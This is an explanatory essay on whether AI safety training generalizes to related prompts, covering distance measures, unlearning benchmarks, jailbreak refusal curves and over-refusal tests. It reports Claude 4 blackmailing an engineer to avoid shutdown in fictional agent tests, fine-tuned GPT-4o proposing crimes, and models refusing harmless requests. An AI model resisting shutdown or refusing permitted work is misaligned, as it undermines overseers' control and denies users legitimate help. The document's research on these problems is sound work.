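# How far trained safety behavior carries to new but related situations

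## What does it mean for safety training to spread?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and developers train it in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, and picks up languages, facts, skills and some ugly material. During fine-tuning, developers train it on much less data to act as an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests and respond with care to people in distress.

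Safety training uses few examples compared with what people type to a publicly available model. A trained behavior spreads, or generalizes, when it appears in situations that training did not include. Many of these situations are close in meaning to a training example and are called its semantic neighbors. A semantic neighbor might be the same request in different words, or a plea that hints at what the example stated plainly.

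### How a model learns to refuse and to care

In supervised fine-tuning, a training example is a prompt together with the response that the developer wants. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the wanted response y more probable after the prompt x. It does this by lowering the average of −log p(y | x) over all the examples. The examples used to teach refusal can be simple. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, trained a small open model on 800 illegal instructions, each paired with a direct refusal, and 2,500 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. Without the ordinary requests, the easiest thing for the model to learn would be to refuse everything.

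A caring response takes more writing. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) drew on more than 170 clinicians. Some wrote ideal replies to mental-health prompts, and others rated the models' responses. One sample reply is to a person terrified that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. It takes the fear seriously without confirming the belief, offers a short exercise to ease panic, and suggests talking to a friend or a professional.

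In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of learning from example answers. A scoring system rewards the better responses, and training makes similar ones more likely. For sensitive conversations, Anthropic bases the reward on people's feedback about how its Claude models should act and on data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character.

Both methods change weights that the model uses for everything else too, rather than storing a rule for it to look up. A change made for one prompt therefore also alters the responses to others, which is why trained behavior spreads and why there is no simple way to tell where it will stop.

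### Why the examples never cover everything

A single request can vary in wording, language, length and stated purpose, in the conversation before it, and in the tools available to the model. Each of these multiplies the number of possible situations. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a companion to the company's public description of how its models should behave, acknowledges that training "can never fully cover the space of all possible behaviors". It adds that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways when the situation changes.

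Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chat. When testers had the model act as an agent, using software tools, in fictional dilemmas, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to the lack of agent scenarios in safety training. It suggests that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories when safety training gave it little guidance.

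Developers count on safety training to spread to new situations. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it wrote that models need to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules" to show good judgment in novel situations. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, likewise asks for judgment in situations that instructions don't cover.

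In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety-trained chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, still gave harmful answers to suitably altered requests. One was that the objectives of training can conflict. The other, which they called "mismatched generalization", was that pretraining covers a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that safety training doesn't cover. When a request calls on one of those abilities, the model answers competently instead of refusing. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not fix this and might make it worse, unless safety training broadened along with ability. Their results come from models that are now several generations old, but the definition is still useful because it ties how far safety training must reach to how much the model can do.

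### Four kinds of neighbor

A model might be trained on two examples, a refusal and a caring response. In the first, a user asks for help secretly reading a partner's private messages, and the model declines. In the second, a user writes that they feel hopeless and see no point in going on, and the model responds warmly, asks whether they are safe and tells them where to find help. Each example has four kinds of neighboring situations.

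| Neighbor | Of the refusal | Of the caring response |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same request in slang or in stiff formal prose. The model should refuse. | The same despair in other words. The model should respond with the same care. |
| Related harm or need | A request to track the partner's location in secret. The model should refuse, for the same reason. | A user who has just lost a parent and cannot sleep. The model should respond with care, but care fitted to grief. |
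| Indirect phrasing | The user never says whose phone it is, though the details suggest that its owner must not find out. The model should ask, or refuse. | The user asks only who would look after their dog if they were gone. The model should notice what this may mean and gently ask. |
| Harmless request with shared words | The user asks how to tell whether a partner is secretly reading their messages. The model should answer in full. | A student writes that exam week is killing them and asks for a timetable. The model should make the timetable. |

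In the bottom row, the user who wonders whether a partner is reading their messages uses almost the same words as the user in the training example, but may be the victim of what the refusal is meant to prevent. Indirect phrasings are hard because the model cannot check its guess about what the user means, so the best response is often a question.

The developer decides what counts as the right response. OpenAI explains many of its decisions by showing a good and a bad reply to the same borderline prompt. For example, a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company should get the plan, and a reply that first demands an ethical justification breaks OpenAI's guidelines.

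### Spreading too little and too far

Safety training spreads too little when the behavior is missing where someone needs it, as when the model refuses the original request but complies with a paraphrase, or misses the plea about the dog. It spreads too far when the behavior appears where it is unwanted, as when the worried partner gets a refusal or the student gets a crisis line number. Both errors can happen in the same response. A model that has learned to shut down any talk of self-harm may do so to a person who needed somebody to talk to, in which case refusal has spread too far and care has not spread far enough.

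A single refusal rate cannot show both how often a model answers harmful prompts and how often it refuses harmless ones. Suppose half the prompts in a test are harmful and half are harmless. If a model refuses a share h of the harmful prompts and a share o of the harmless ones, its overall refusal rate is (h + o)/2. A model with h at 95 percent and o at 5 percent scores 50 percent. So does a model with h at 60 percent and o at 40 percent, which is far worse on both counts, and so does one that refuses at random half the time. Testing only on harmful prompts doesn't help, because a model that refuses everything then gets a perfect score. Many published safety figures have the same problem. In an October 2025 addendum to the safety report for GPT-5, OpenAI's main measure was "not_unsafe", the share of responses that contain nothing its policies disallow, so every needless refusal counts as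 a pass. Tests of over-refusal measure o by using harmless requests that look dangerous.

### What a test of spread needs

A tester first has to say which situations count as near. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, define the neighborhood of a prompt x as every naturally occurring prompt x′ for which

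1 − cos(Enc(x), Enc(x′)) < ε

Here Enc turns a text into its embedding, cos is the cosine similarity (1 when two embeddings point the same way), and ε is the radius that the tester picks. The definition measures only closeness, so a paraphrase and a harmless look-alike can both fall within the radius, though they call for opposite responses. Addepalli and colleagues also warn that someone could craft a prompt that is close by this measure but means something quite different.

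Tests of safety training differ in how far they depart from the training data. An in-distribution test uses new prompts of the same kind as the training examples, while an out-of-distribution test uses new prompts of a different kind. Wang and colleagues counted blunt harmful instructions as in-distribution, though they came from collections not used in training, and used four kinds of disguised or reframed requests as out-of-distribution tests. Their model did well on the blunt instructions, even after training on only 800 refusals, but poorly on the other requests. The line between the two kinds of test is partly a matter of judgment, but ignoring it can make a problem look solved when it isn't. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on dilemmas built like the ones in their test, its misconduct on that test fell, but its scores on separate automated audits showed no such improvement.

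Finally, researchers have to label the responses, usually thousands of them. They mostly use a judge model, a second language model that reads and classifies each response. Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe a careful version in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. Their judge receives OpenAI's guidelines, the conversation and a short note on what compliance means in that case. It scores the response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the response passes if the median score is 6 or 7. Guo and Wolfe also checked the notes against human labels, which is sensible because judges have weaknesses too. For example, *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that safety classifiers can learn to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign that a response is harmless.

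### A general concept, or the surface of the examples?

One hypothesis is that safety training teaches a model something general, either a concept such as "this would hurt someone" or a whole character who cares about not hurting people. The trained behavior should then carry over to paraphrases, related harms and hints of harm, but not to harmless requests that look similar. The other hypothesis is that training ties the behavior to surface features of the examples, such as certain words, a blunt tone or the format of a chat. The behavior should then fail on paraphrases that lack those features and misfire on harmless requests that have them. Measuring both errors helps distinguish surface learning from greater caution, because a model that is merely more cautious will miss fewer harmful requests but misfire on more harmless ones, whereas a model that has learned surface features should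 make both errors.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops the first hypothesis most fully. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. One piece of evidence is that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on incorrect car maintenance advice, began proposing bank robbery and Ponzi schemes as ways to make money. OpenAI traced this sort of spread to a feature inside the model that corresponds to a "misaligned persona". Narrow training can evidently change a whole character, but this doesn't show that good behavior spreads as readily as bad.

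*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) provides more direct support. Its experiments trained a model to do useful work while staying within an allowance, even though exceeding it would have benefited the model. On 24 new tasks, the model exceeded its allowance less often than before the safety training, even when the allowance was worded in a new way or set separately for each account, which training had not included. When the allowance was increased, the model used the extra room, whereas a model that had only become more timid in general would have held back. Still, the new tasks resembled the training tasks in most other ways, so the behavior only had to carry over to closely related situations.

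For the second hypothesis, Wang and colleagues offer both a theory and a look inside the model. They borrow a bound from the mathematics of domain adaptation, which in its informal version runs

error on new data ≤ error on training data + d + λ

where d is the distance between the two sets of data as the model itself represents them, and λ is an error that no amount of training removes. If the model has learned a concept, a disguised request should land near the blunt ones internally, and d should be small. In their refusal-trained model it was large. Blunt harmful instructions formed a group of their own, while the disguised ones lay mixed in with harmless requests. The authors put this down to "superficial shortcuts" in the training data. A bound of this form only permits failure, though, and does not predict it.

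Their other finding suggests the opposite. When they drew up to 128 responses to each prompt and kept the best, harmful compliance on the disguised requests fell by an average of 60 percent. They conclude that the model has the knowledge it needs but fails to use it consistently. This may be too generous. A model that refuses a prompt only 2 percent of the time has more than a 90 percent chance of refusing it at least once in 128 independent tries. The experiment establishes that the disposition to refuse was weak in these cases but not wholly absent.

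Both hypotheses can be true of the same model. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved more in their fictional dilemmas when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. It looks like Claude learned a character, but one that depends on a surface cue, its own name. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes a mechanism that would produce this mixture. If a model has several ways of behaving, each tied to different cues, further training may change which one appears and leave the others intact. The researchers deliberately built this flaw into their models, so we don't yet know how often it arises on its own.

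The examples alone also don't determine what a model learns from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents that discussed a different set of guidelines, then gave both identical fine-tuning. The models learned different values.

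## How is the distance between a training example and a new situation measured?

Researchers measure the distance between a new prompt and a training example in several ways, with no agreed standard. The choice of measure can determine whether a trained behavior seems to spread widely or hardly at all.

### Five ways to measure distance

The most common measure compares sentence embeddings, which a separate embedding model produces. For two embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity is

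cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a distance. This is cheap, works on any two texts and recognizes paraphrases that share few words. Its weakness is that an embedding mostly reflects what a text is about, so a request to read a partner's messages in secret and the worried partner's question can have nearly identical embeddings despite their opposite intents.

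A tester with access to the model's weights can instead compare the model's internal states. As the model reads a prompt, each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of several thousand numbers. Two prompts are close by this measure if the model represents them similarly, and that representation may include whether the request looks harmful. But a prompt produces one list per token per layer, and the many ways of combining them into a single list give different distances.

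A third measure of distance is a text's rank when a search system sorts a large collection by similarity to a target. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, 2025) ranks Wikipedia articles this way. Ranks are easy to work with because every target has a first, a fiftieth and a five-hundredth neighbor, but they don't show how many articles are closely related to the target. Rinberg and colleagues note that the 400th article from "Influenza" may still be closely related to it, while the 50th from "Hadza people of Tanzania" may already be drifting off topic. Words with two meanings also produce misleading ranks. For example, the article nearest to "Agent Orange", the herbicide, is about an album of the same name.

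Testers can measure distance by harm category, ignoring wording. Safety policies often sort harms into a tree, with "secret surveillance" under "privacy", for example, and the tester counts the steps from one harm to another. This measure comes closest to the reason for a refusal, but it is coarse, treats every step as equal and depends on who drew the tree. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones have no place in the tree, so the measure can't be used to study over-refusal.

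Finally, a tester can create the distance by rewriting a training example in controlled degrees, from a few changed words to a new structure or language. The intent stays fixed, so the tester knows the right response, and harmless requests can be rewritten in the same way. But it is hard to know whether the steps are equal for the model. Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Game*, applied 13 standard rewrites to prompts and recorded the internal states of seven models. Each rewrite moved the states in much the same way whatever the prompt. A single scaling and a single shift, x → αx + b, accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation on prompts held back from the fit. Undoing a rewrite also moved the states back in nearly the opposite direction. These results held for an average over the first layer, but the pattern broke down at the final token of the last layer,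 where in one model a rewrite and its reversal shifted the states in almost the same direction. Whether a rewrite has a regular effect can therefore depend on which internal states are measured.

### From a distance to a curve

To see how far a behavior spreads, a tester runs many prompts through the model before and after training, groups the prompts by their distance from the training examples, and plots the average change in each group against distance. The curve's height on the left shows how strongly training changed the behavior near its examples, and its slope shows how quickly the effect fades. If the right end stays high, the training changed the model almost everywhere.

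RippleBench makes this precise for unlearning, which means removing selected knowledge from a trained model. It rests on three definitions. The first, the knowledge-delta, is the loss of performance on a concept c:

Δ(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c)

Here θ is the original model, θ′ is the altered one, and U is a score such as the share of questions answered correctly. The second is the semantic distance d(c, c′), which can be any non-negative number that reflects how close two concepts are. It need not even be the same in both directions. The third, the ripple effect, combines them:

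R(x) = the average of Δ(c′) over all concepts c′ with d(c, c′) = x

Rinberg and colleagues built their benchmark from WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on topics related to bioweapons. A language model reduced the questions to 584 topics. For each topic, a search system retrieved the 1,000 nearest Wikipedia articles, and the language model listed facts from each article and wrote five questions about them. For the topic "Influenza B virus", the ten nearest articles cover other kinds of flu, those from about the 50th to the 100th include rhinoviruses, and those past the 500th include lists of films. The benchmark has 352,961 questions on 70,706 topics.

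The researchers then tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The original model scored well at every distance. All eight altered models lost accuracy on the nearest topics, and most of them recovered gradually with distance, though some loss was still visible past the 50th article. Two methods, GradDiff and TAR, cut accuracy on the nearest topics by more than 25 percent and left large losses at all distances. In general, the methods that erased more near the target also did more damage far away. The curve for another method, ELM, was almost the same in four model families, which suggests that the method determines its shape more than the model does. (One of the four, Zephyr, is itself a fine-tuned Mistral, so they are not fully independent.)

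Rinberg and colleagues also found that the altered models did much worse on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on questions about the nearest articles. They call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and take it as a sign that unlearning suppresses particular examples rather than concepts. The gap is large when they plot accuracy against rank but substantially smaller when they plot it against cosine similarity, because ranking exaggerates small differences among close neighbors. They rule out a fault in the benchmark because human testers found no decline in question quality with distance. But the testers saw only the generated questions, and the gap may exist because the original questions are harder.

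An uneven answer key may also distort the curves. The correct answer is C for 44 percent of the generated questions and D for only 8 percent. The researchers consider this harmless to the comparison because both models see the same questions. But it would matter if unlearning made a model favor one letter, since a model that always picked C would score 44 percent whatever it knew.

RippleBench measures knowledge, not refusal. A model can refuse to give an answer it knows, or answer wrongly because it has lost the knowledge. A developer generally wants unlearning to remove much of the model's knowledge near the target and little far away. For refusal, the developer needs separate curves for harmful and harmless prompts, because the refusal rate should stay high at every distance for harmful prompts and near zero for harmless ones.

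Even in unlearning, a wide spread is sometimes useful. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* reports that models made to forget one kind of harmful knowledge also lost other, untargeted harmful knowledge. This helps when the aim is to stop a model from giving dangerous answers, whereas the losses in RippleBench are mostly damage.

### Refusal against distance from the training examples

Most studies of refusal training report one average, which can hide a steep drop in refusals as prompts become less like the training examples. In a typical case, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) collected nearly 10,000 jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a random 80 percent of them. Harmful compliance fell from 46 to 7 percent. But because the split was random, the test prompts came from the same pool as the training examples, and many probably closely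 resemble one of them.

In May 2026, Paul Wang of Sorbonne University gave a seminar talk, *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*, about an experiment that reports refusal as a curve over distance instead of an average. The full results are in *The Evaluation Game*, which Wang wrote with three colleagues. They fine-tuned three open models to refuse 47 jailbreaks, chosen because each had many close neighbors in a large public collection. Training repeated these prompts about 34 times for each model, for a total of 1,600 examples, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The researchers then sampled ten replies to each of 2,999 other jailbreaks, and a judge model labeled each reply as refusal, compliance or ambiguous.

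The distance of a test prompt p is its distance to the nearest training prompt q:

z(p) = min over q of ‖φ(p) − φ(q)‖

Here φ turns a prompt into a single list of numbers, using the internal states of the model before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues report three versions of φ. One takes the last layer's state at the final token, and another averages the last layer's states over all tokens. The third, which they call spectral, averages the states over all layers and then finds the direction that accounts for most of what the tokens have in common. They rescaled each distance to between 0 and 1 and fitted a curve of refusal rate against distance. The curve is flat near the training prompts, then slopes, and is flat again far away. The table gives the refusal rates on the two flat parts.

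| Model | All test prompts, before → after training | Spectral, near → far | Final token, near → far | Average over tokens, near → far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% → 81% | 100% → 22% | 89% → 49% | 93% → 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% → 86% | 96% → 57% | 90% → 68% | 86% → 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% → 74% | 87% → 26% | 80% → 46% | 74% → 44% |

Refusal fell with distance in all three models and by all three measures. The averages in the second column would probably be lower on a test set drawn at random, which would contain more distant prompts. The researchers picked 2,615 of the 2,999 test prompts because they were close to the 47 training prompts or to others like them.

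Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning produces "only local generalization". The Llama result fits that conclusion. On prompts far from the training prompts by the spectral measure, the fine-tuned model refused 22 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent on the whole test set before training. The Mistral result fits less well, because the fine-tuned model still refused 57 percent of distant prompts, compared with 12 percent of the whole test set before training. The fitted curves also show refusal rates after training rather than how much they changed. If a model refused distant prompts unusually rarely or often before training, part of the slope would not be due to the new examples.

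The models kept their general abilities, and each refused at most one of 30 ordinary harmless requests. None of those requests resembled a jailbreak, so the check could not show whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests that do.

The same paper works out what would happen if training protected only a neighborhood of radius ε around each example. In its simplest case, a tester has five attacks spaced evenly around a circle of length 1, and the developer can make new training examples by moving old ones a third of the way round. If ε is below 1/15, the moved copies never land close enough to an attack to help, and the tester succeeds five times before the developer has covered everything. If ε is just above 1/15, the tester succeeds only three times. A small increase in ε can therefore save the developer a good deal of work. Real protection fades more gradually, however. On the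 spectral scale, Llama's refusal rate begins to fall at 0.04 and levels off only at 0.47.

### A different measure, a different conclusion

The choice of measure can change the shape of the curve as well as its slope. In a second set of runs, which adjusted slightly more weights, Qwen's refusal rate fell with distance from 98 to 32 percent under the spectral measure. When the researchers averaged over tokens instead, using the same prompts and answers, the best-fitting curve peaked in the middle, and they could not tell whether it ended lower than it started.

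For example, suppose a developer trains a model to refuse blunt requests to read a partner's messages in secret. A tester then tries four groups of 100 harmful prompts each. Two groups concern the same harm, and two concern taking money from the partner's account. For each harm, one group makes the request bluntly and the other only hints at what the user wants.

| Invented test prompts | Embedding distance | Steps between harm categories | Refusal rate |
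|---|---|---|---|
| Same harm, blunt | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
| Different harm, blunt | 0.2 | 2 | 85% |
| Same harm, hinted at | 0.3 | 0 | 40% |
| Different harm, hinted at | 0.4 | 2 | 35% |

As embedding distance grows, refusal drops from 90 to 35 percent, and the tester concludes that the training fades quickly. When the tester groups the prompts by harm category instead, the average refusal rate is 65 percent for the same harm and 60 percent for the different one, so the training seems to carry over almost completely. Both calculations are correct. The two results differ because refusal depends heavily on wording, and the model refuses 87.5 percent of the blunt prompts but only 37.5 percent of the hints. The developer should add examples that hint at harm. Someone who saw only the embedding curve might have added examples of new kinds of harm instead.

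### Which dimensions matter?

Nobody knows which dimensions of distance matter for safety behavior, and "distance from the training data" may not mean much for text at all. If a network learns a function of one number from examples between 0 and 10, then 11 is near the training data and 1,000 is far from it. Prompts have no such order. They differ in topic, tone, length, language, intent and many other ways, and a model may be sensitive to differences that no tester has thought of. Defining a distant prompt as one that is unfamiliar to the model doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves open what makes a prompt unfamiliar.

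High dimensionality also makes distance harder to measure, because nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular to one another. The cosine similarity of two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, or about 0.016 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose internal states have 4,096 numbers. Real prompts are not random directions, but a measure may still separate near from far without showing much about how far. Rinberg and colleagues saw something like this when they asked crowd workers which of two topics was closer to a third. The workers agreed with the search ranking 85 to 97 percent of the time when one topic was very close and the other distant, but no more often than chance when both were distant.

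One approach is to choose the measure that best predicts the results. In all six of Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, the spectral measure predicted refusal far better than the other two. This approach is somewhat circular, because a researcher who tries enough measures will eventually find one by which behavior fades with distance. Agreement across three model families makes luck less likely, but every run used the same 47 training prompts and the same test set. The spectral measure would have to predict refusals for new prompts before anyone could rely on it.

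Researchers can also vary one dimension at a time, as in the invented example, so they don't need a single number for distance. This shows them which of the chosen dimensions matter, but not whether any they left out also matter.

A third approach is to look inside the model for what controls refusal. Earlier work suggested that a single direction in a model's internal states determines whether it refuses. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that several independent directions, and even regions with more than one dimension, can do this. A new prompt could be close to a training example along one of these directions and far from it along another. These directions are better candidates for the dimensions that matter, but the fact that there are several suggests that no single distance will capture them all. Some researchers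 now compare whole personas instead of prompts.

The objection is strong against any claim about distance in general, but much weaker against a claim about a specific measure, because other researchers can test such a claim on new prompts. One example is the claim that Llama's refusals fall from 100 to 22 percent along the spectral scale.

### Secret training data

All these measures need a training example to compare against, and the developers of most deployed models keep their safety training data secret. An outside tester can compute the distance between two test prompts, but not the distance from either prompt to the nearest training example. When a model refuses an unusual request, the tester can't tell whether the behavior carried over from very different examples or the developer trained the model on an almost identical request.

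Open weights don't solve this. Wang and colleagues knew how far each test prompt was from their own 47 prompts, but the developers had already fine-tuned the three models, and most of the models' earlier refusals presumably came from that fine-tuning. A test prompt that was far from the 47 may have been close to an example in the developers' unpublished data.

Developers have a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to keep their safety training data secret. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that later fine-tuning does more damage to a model's safety training when the new data is similar to the safety data in the model's internal representations, even if the new data is harmless. Someone who had the safety data could design a similar fine-tuning set to remove the model's safety training.

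When the safety training data is secret, testers can use a public collection of refusals instead, which assumes that the two are alike. They can also fine-tune an open model themselves, but the results then describe that model rather than the original one. *At the Edge of Understanding* counts the features active in a model's internal state at a prompt's final token, which requires no access to the model's training data. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the state into 65,536 possible features. Because the count does not refer to any particular training example, it cannot distinguish what a model learned in safety training from what it learned in pretraining.

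Developers can measure this distance because they have their own safety data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* proposes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic compare a customer's fine-tuning data with their safety data before fine-tuning a model on it. Developers could use the same calculation to tell outside testers how far their prompts lie from the safety data, without releasing any of that data. Testers would have to trust the figures, and developers would have to limit how many they gave out, because someone with enough distances could work out roughly where the safety examples are.

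## How do researchers find where refusal starts and stops?

A tester who has never seen a model's safety data can still look for its refusal boundary, the line between prompts it refuses and prompts it answers. In neighborhood testing, the tester starts from one prompt, writes variants that mean the same thing, and checks whether the model treats them all alike. Unlike a boundary pair, which contains one request the model should refuse and one it should answer, a neighborhood contains only prompts that call for the same response. If the model refuses some variants and answers others, some of those responses must be wrong.

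### From a seed prompt to a score

The starting prompt, or seed, is most informative when it lies near the boundary between refusal and compliance, and such prompts are hard to write. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way to screen them. The experimenters sent each candidate to Claude Opus 5 four times and had two judge models label the responses. They kept a candidate if the judges agreed on at least three of its responses and both labeled at least one a refusal. When a language model wrote candidates from a written specification, only 10 percent passed. When it was given examples of requests that Opus 5 had declined and others that it had answered, 70 percent passed. Of Opus 5's own guesses at what it would find hard, 22.5 percent passed. Seeds chosen this way show how a model behaves near its boundary, so the failure rates they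 produce don't carry over to ordinary use.

The tester then rewrites the seed, or has a language model do it, changing the vocabulary, tone, grammar or length. Some rewrites also change the meaning, so the tester filters them, often by requiring a minimum cosine similarity between the embeddings of each rewrite and the seed. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, instead used a judge model to check whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning, after first testing the judge on a standard set of sentence pairs.

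Researchers then give each variant to the model, preferably several times. A model usually picks each token at random from a set of likely ones, so it can refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt the next time. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token.

Once a person, a judge model or a list of set phrases has labeled the responses, the tester scores their agreement. The simplest score is the share of responses with the most common label. If a model refuses four variants and answers one, the score is 0.8. Another is entropy,

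H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of responses with each label. It is 0 when all the labels match and about 0.72 in the example. Neither score shows whether the responses are right, since a model that refuses every variant of a harmless question is perfectly consistent.

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested models on 300 requests, each in an original wording and two paraphrases. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 treated all three wordings alike for 87 to 89 percent of the requests, and GPT-5.2 did so for 75 percent. Gondil concludes that models are rarely truly uncertain, because almost no request had a refusal rate between 40 and 60 percent. That result was nearly guaranteed, since three wordings allow only rates of 0, 33, 67 and 100 percent. Finding requests that a model refuses about half the time takes more wordings or more samples.

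### ParaGuard and the Confusion Index

The largest neighborhood test of over-refusal is ParaGuard, which Anonto, Al Nahiyan and colleagues (2025), in *When Safety Blocks Sense*, built from three public collections of test prompts. They drew 2,000 seeds and generated five variants of each by swapping words, changing the level of formality, softening or hardening key terms, and rewriting more freely. A variant had to pass three filters:

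- Its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to the seed's.
- Its characters overlapped with the seed's by at most 0.90 on the Jaccard index (shared items divided by all items), which removes trivial edits.
- Three classifiers, for toxicity, hate speech and general safety, gave it a combined risk score between 0.30 and 0.70.

The finished set has 10,724 prompts. If all the seeds stayed in, about 87 percent of the variants passed.

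The researchers wrapped every prompt in a fixed safety instruction, ran it at temperature 0, and marked the response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "can't" or "sorry". For each refused prompt r, they found the five accepted prompts with the most similar embeddings. These could come from any seed. The Confusion Index is the average of a score over those five neighbors:

CI(r) = (1/5) Σ CS(a, r)

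CS(a, r) = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

All three signals compare the refused prompt r with an accepted prompt a. Drift is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of their matched tokens. Probability shift is the average difference between the probabilities that the model gives to their tokens. Perplexity measures how surprising a whole text is to the model,

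PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token))

with the sum running over the n tokens of x, and perplexity contrast is the difference between the two prompts' perplexities, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The researchers chose the weights by a grid search. They also report the standard deviation of the index, which they call Confusion Depth, and the share of refusals with an index of at least 0.75, which they call the Confusion Rate.

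| Model | Prompts refused | Mean Confusion Index | Confusion Depth | Confusion Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 0.028 | 50.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 0.029 | 47.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 0.038 | 40.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 0.715 | 0.040 | 20.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 0.683 | 0.035 | 2.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.034 | 0.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 0.031 | 41.3% |
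| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 0.033 | 6.1% |
| o3 | 8.1% | 0.743 | 0.030 | 29.7% |

Anonto and colleagues interpret the table as evidence that a model's refusal rate doesn't show how sensibly it refuses. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refuse equally often, but Mistral's Confusion Rate is 41 percent and Qwen's is 0.4 percent. Qwen 3 refuses more often than Qwen 2.5 but has a lower Confusion Rate, so a stricter model isn't necessarily more erratic.

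The contrast is smaller than it looks. The mean index ranges only from 0.67 to 0.75 across all nine models, and the cutoff of 0.75 is at the top of that range, so a small shift in the mean moves a large share of refusals across it. The comparison of the two Qwen models is based on only 2 refusals out of 500 and 5 out of 204. OpenAI doesn't release the token embeddings needed to calculate drift, so the scores for its models presumably rely on a substitute.

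A deeper problem is that the score rises as the two prompts become less alike to the model. If a model refused a prompt and accepted an identical copy, all three signals would be 0, so the clearest contradiction would get the lowest score. The index also doesn't require the five neighbors to be close. The researchers applied it to a safety filter called SafeUnlearn, which blocked 10,421 of the prompts and accepted 303. Those 303 can come from at most 303 of the 2,000 seeds, so the filter accepted no version of most seeds. Yet every blocked prompt scored above 0.60, which the researchers took as a sign of widespread inconsistency. Another filter, which blocked only 2.4 percent of prompts, got nearly the same average. Anonto and colleagues show that, for Mistral 7B, the index measures more than embedding similarity, but that doesn't make it a measure of contradiction. A simpler statistic would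 be the share of refused prompts for which the model accepted another variant of the same seed.

### Did the meaning hold, and was it a refusal?

A similarity of 0.60 is a loose requirement, since even requests with opposite intents can have nearly identical embeddings. Anonto and colleagues label 436 of their prompts as sharing the seed's words while drifting from its meaning. The risk filter is also loose, because it is designed to keep prompts that look somewhat dangerous, and its upper limit of 0.70 admits some that the classifiers rate as more likely unsafe than safe. Two of the three classifiers detect abusive language, which a polite request for something dangerous doesn't contain. Some of ParaGuard's "false" refusals may therefore be correct.

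The researchers also sorted Mistral 7B's refusals by type of prompt. They report that about 60 percent of refusals of safe paraphrases were confused (19 of 32), compared with 28 percent for prompts near risky wording (5 of 18), and conclude that the model refuses more coherently where there is real risk. But in a third group, low-risk paraphrases that shared few words with the seed, 27 percent of refusals were confused (3 of 11). Shared wording seems to explain the difference at least as well as risk does, and the counts are too small to settle which explanation is right.

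Searching for set phrases misclassifies some responses. A helpful answer that tells the user what they can't do counts as a refusal, and a refusal that avoids the listed phrases counts as an answer. The second error matters more for newer models. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified responses from 16 models to 200 harmful prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90 percent of their refusals, but those released in early 2026 did so in only 0 to 4 percent. A search for "sorry" would therefore make the newer models look more permissive than they are. About 10 percent of all refusals were implicit, meaning the model never directly said no. The study used a judge model to classify responses, and its labels for whether a response complied matched human labels in 95 of 100 cases.

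### Why a few failures touch many seeds

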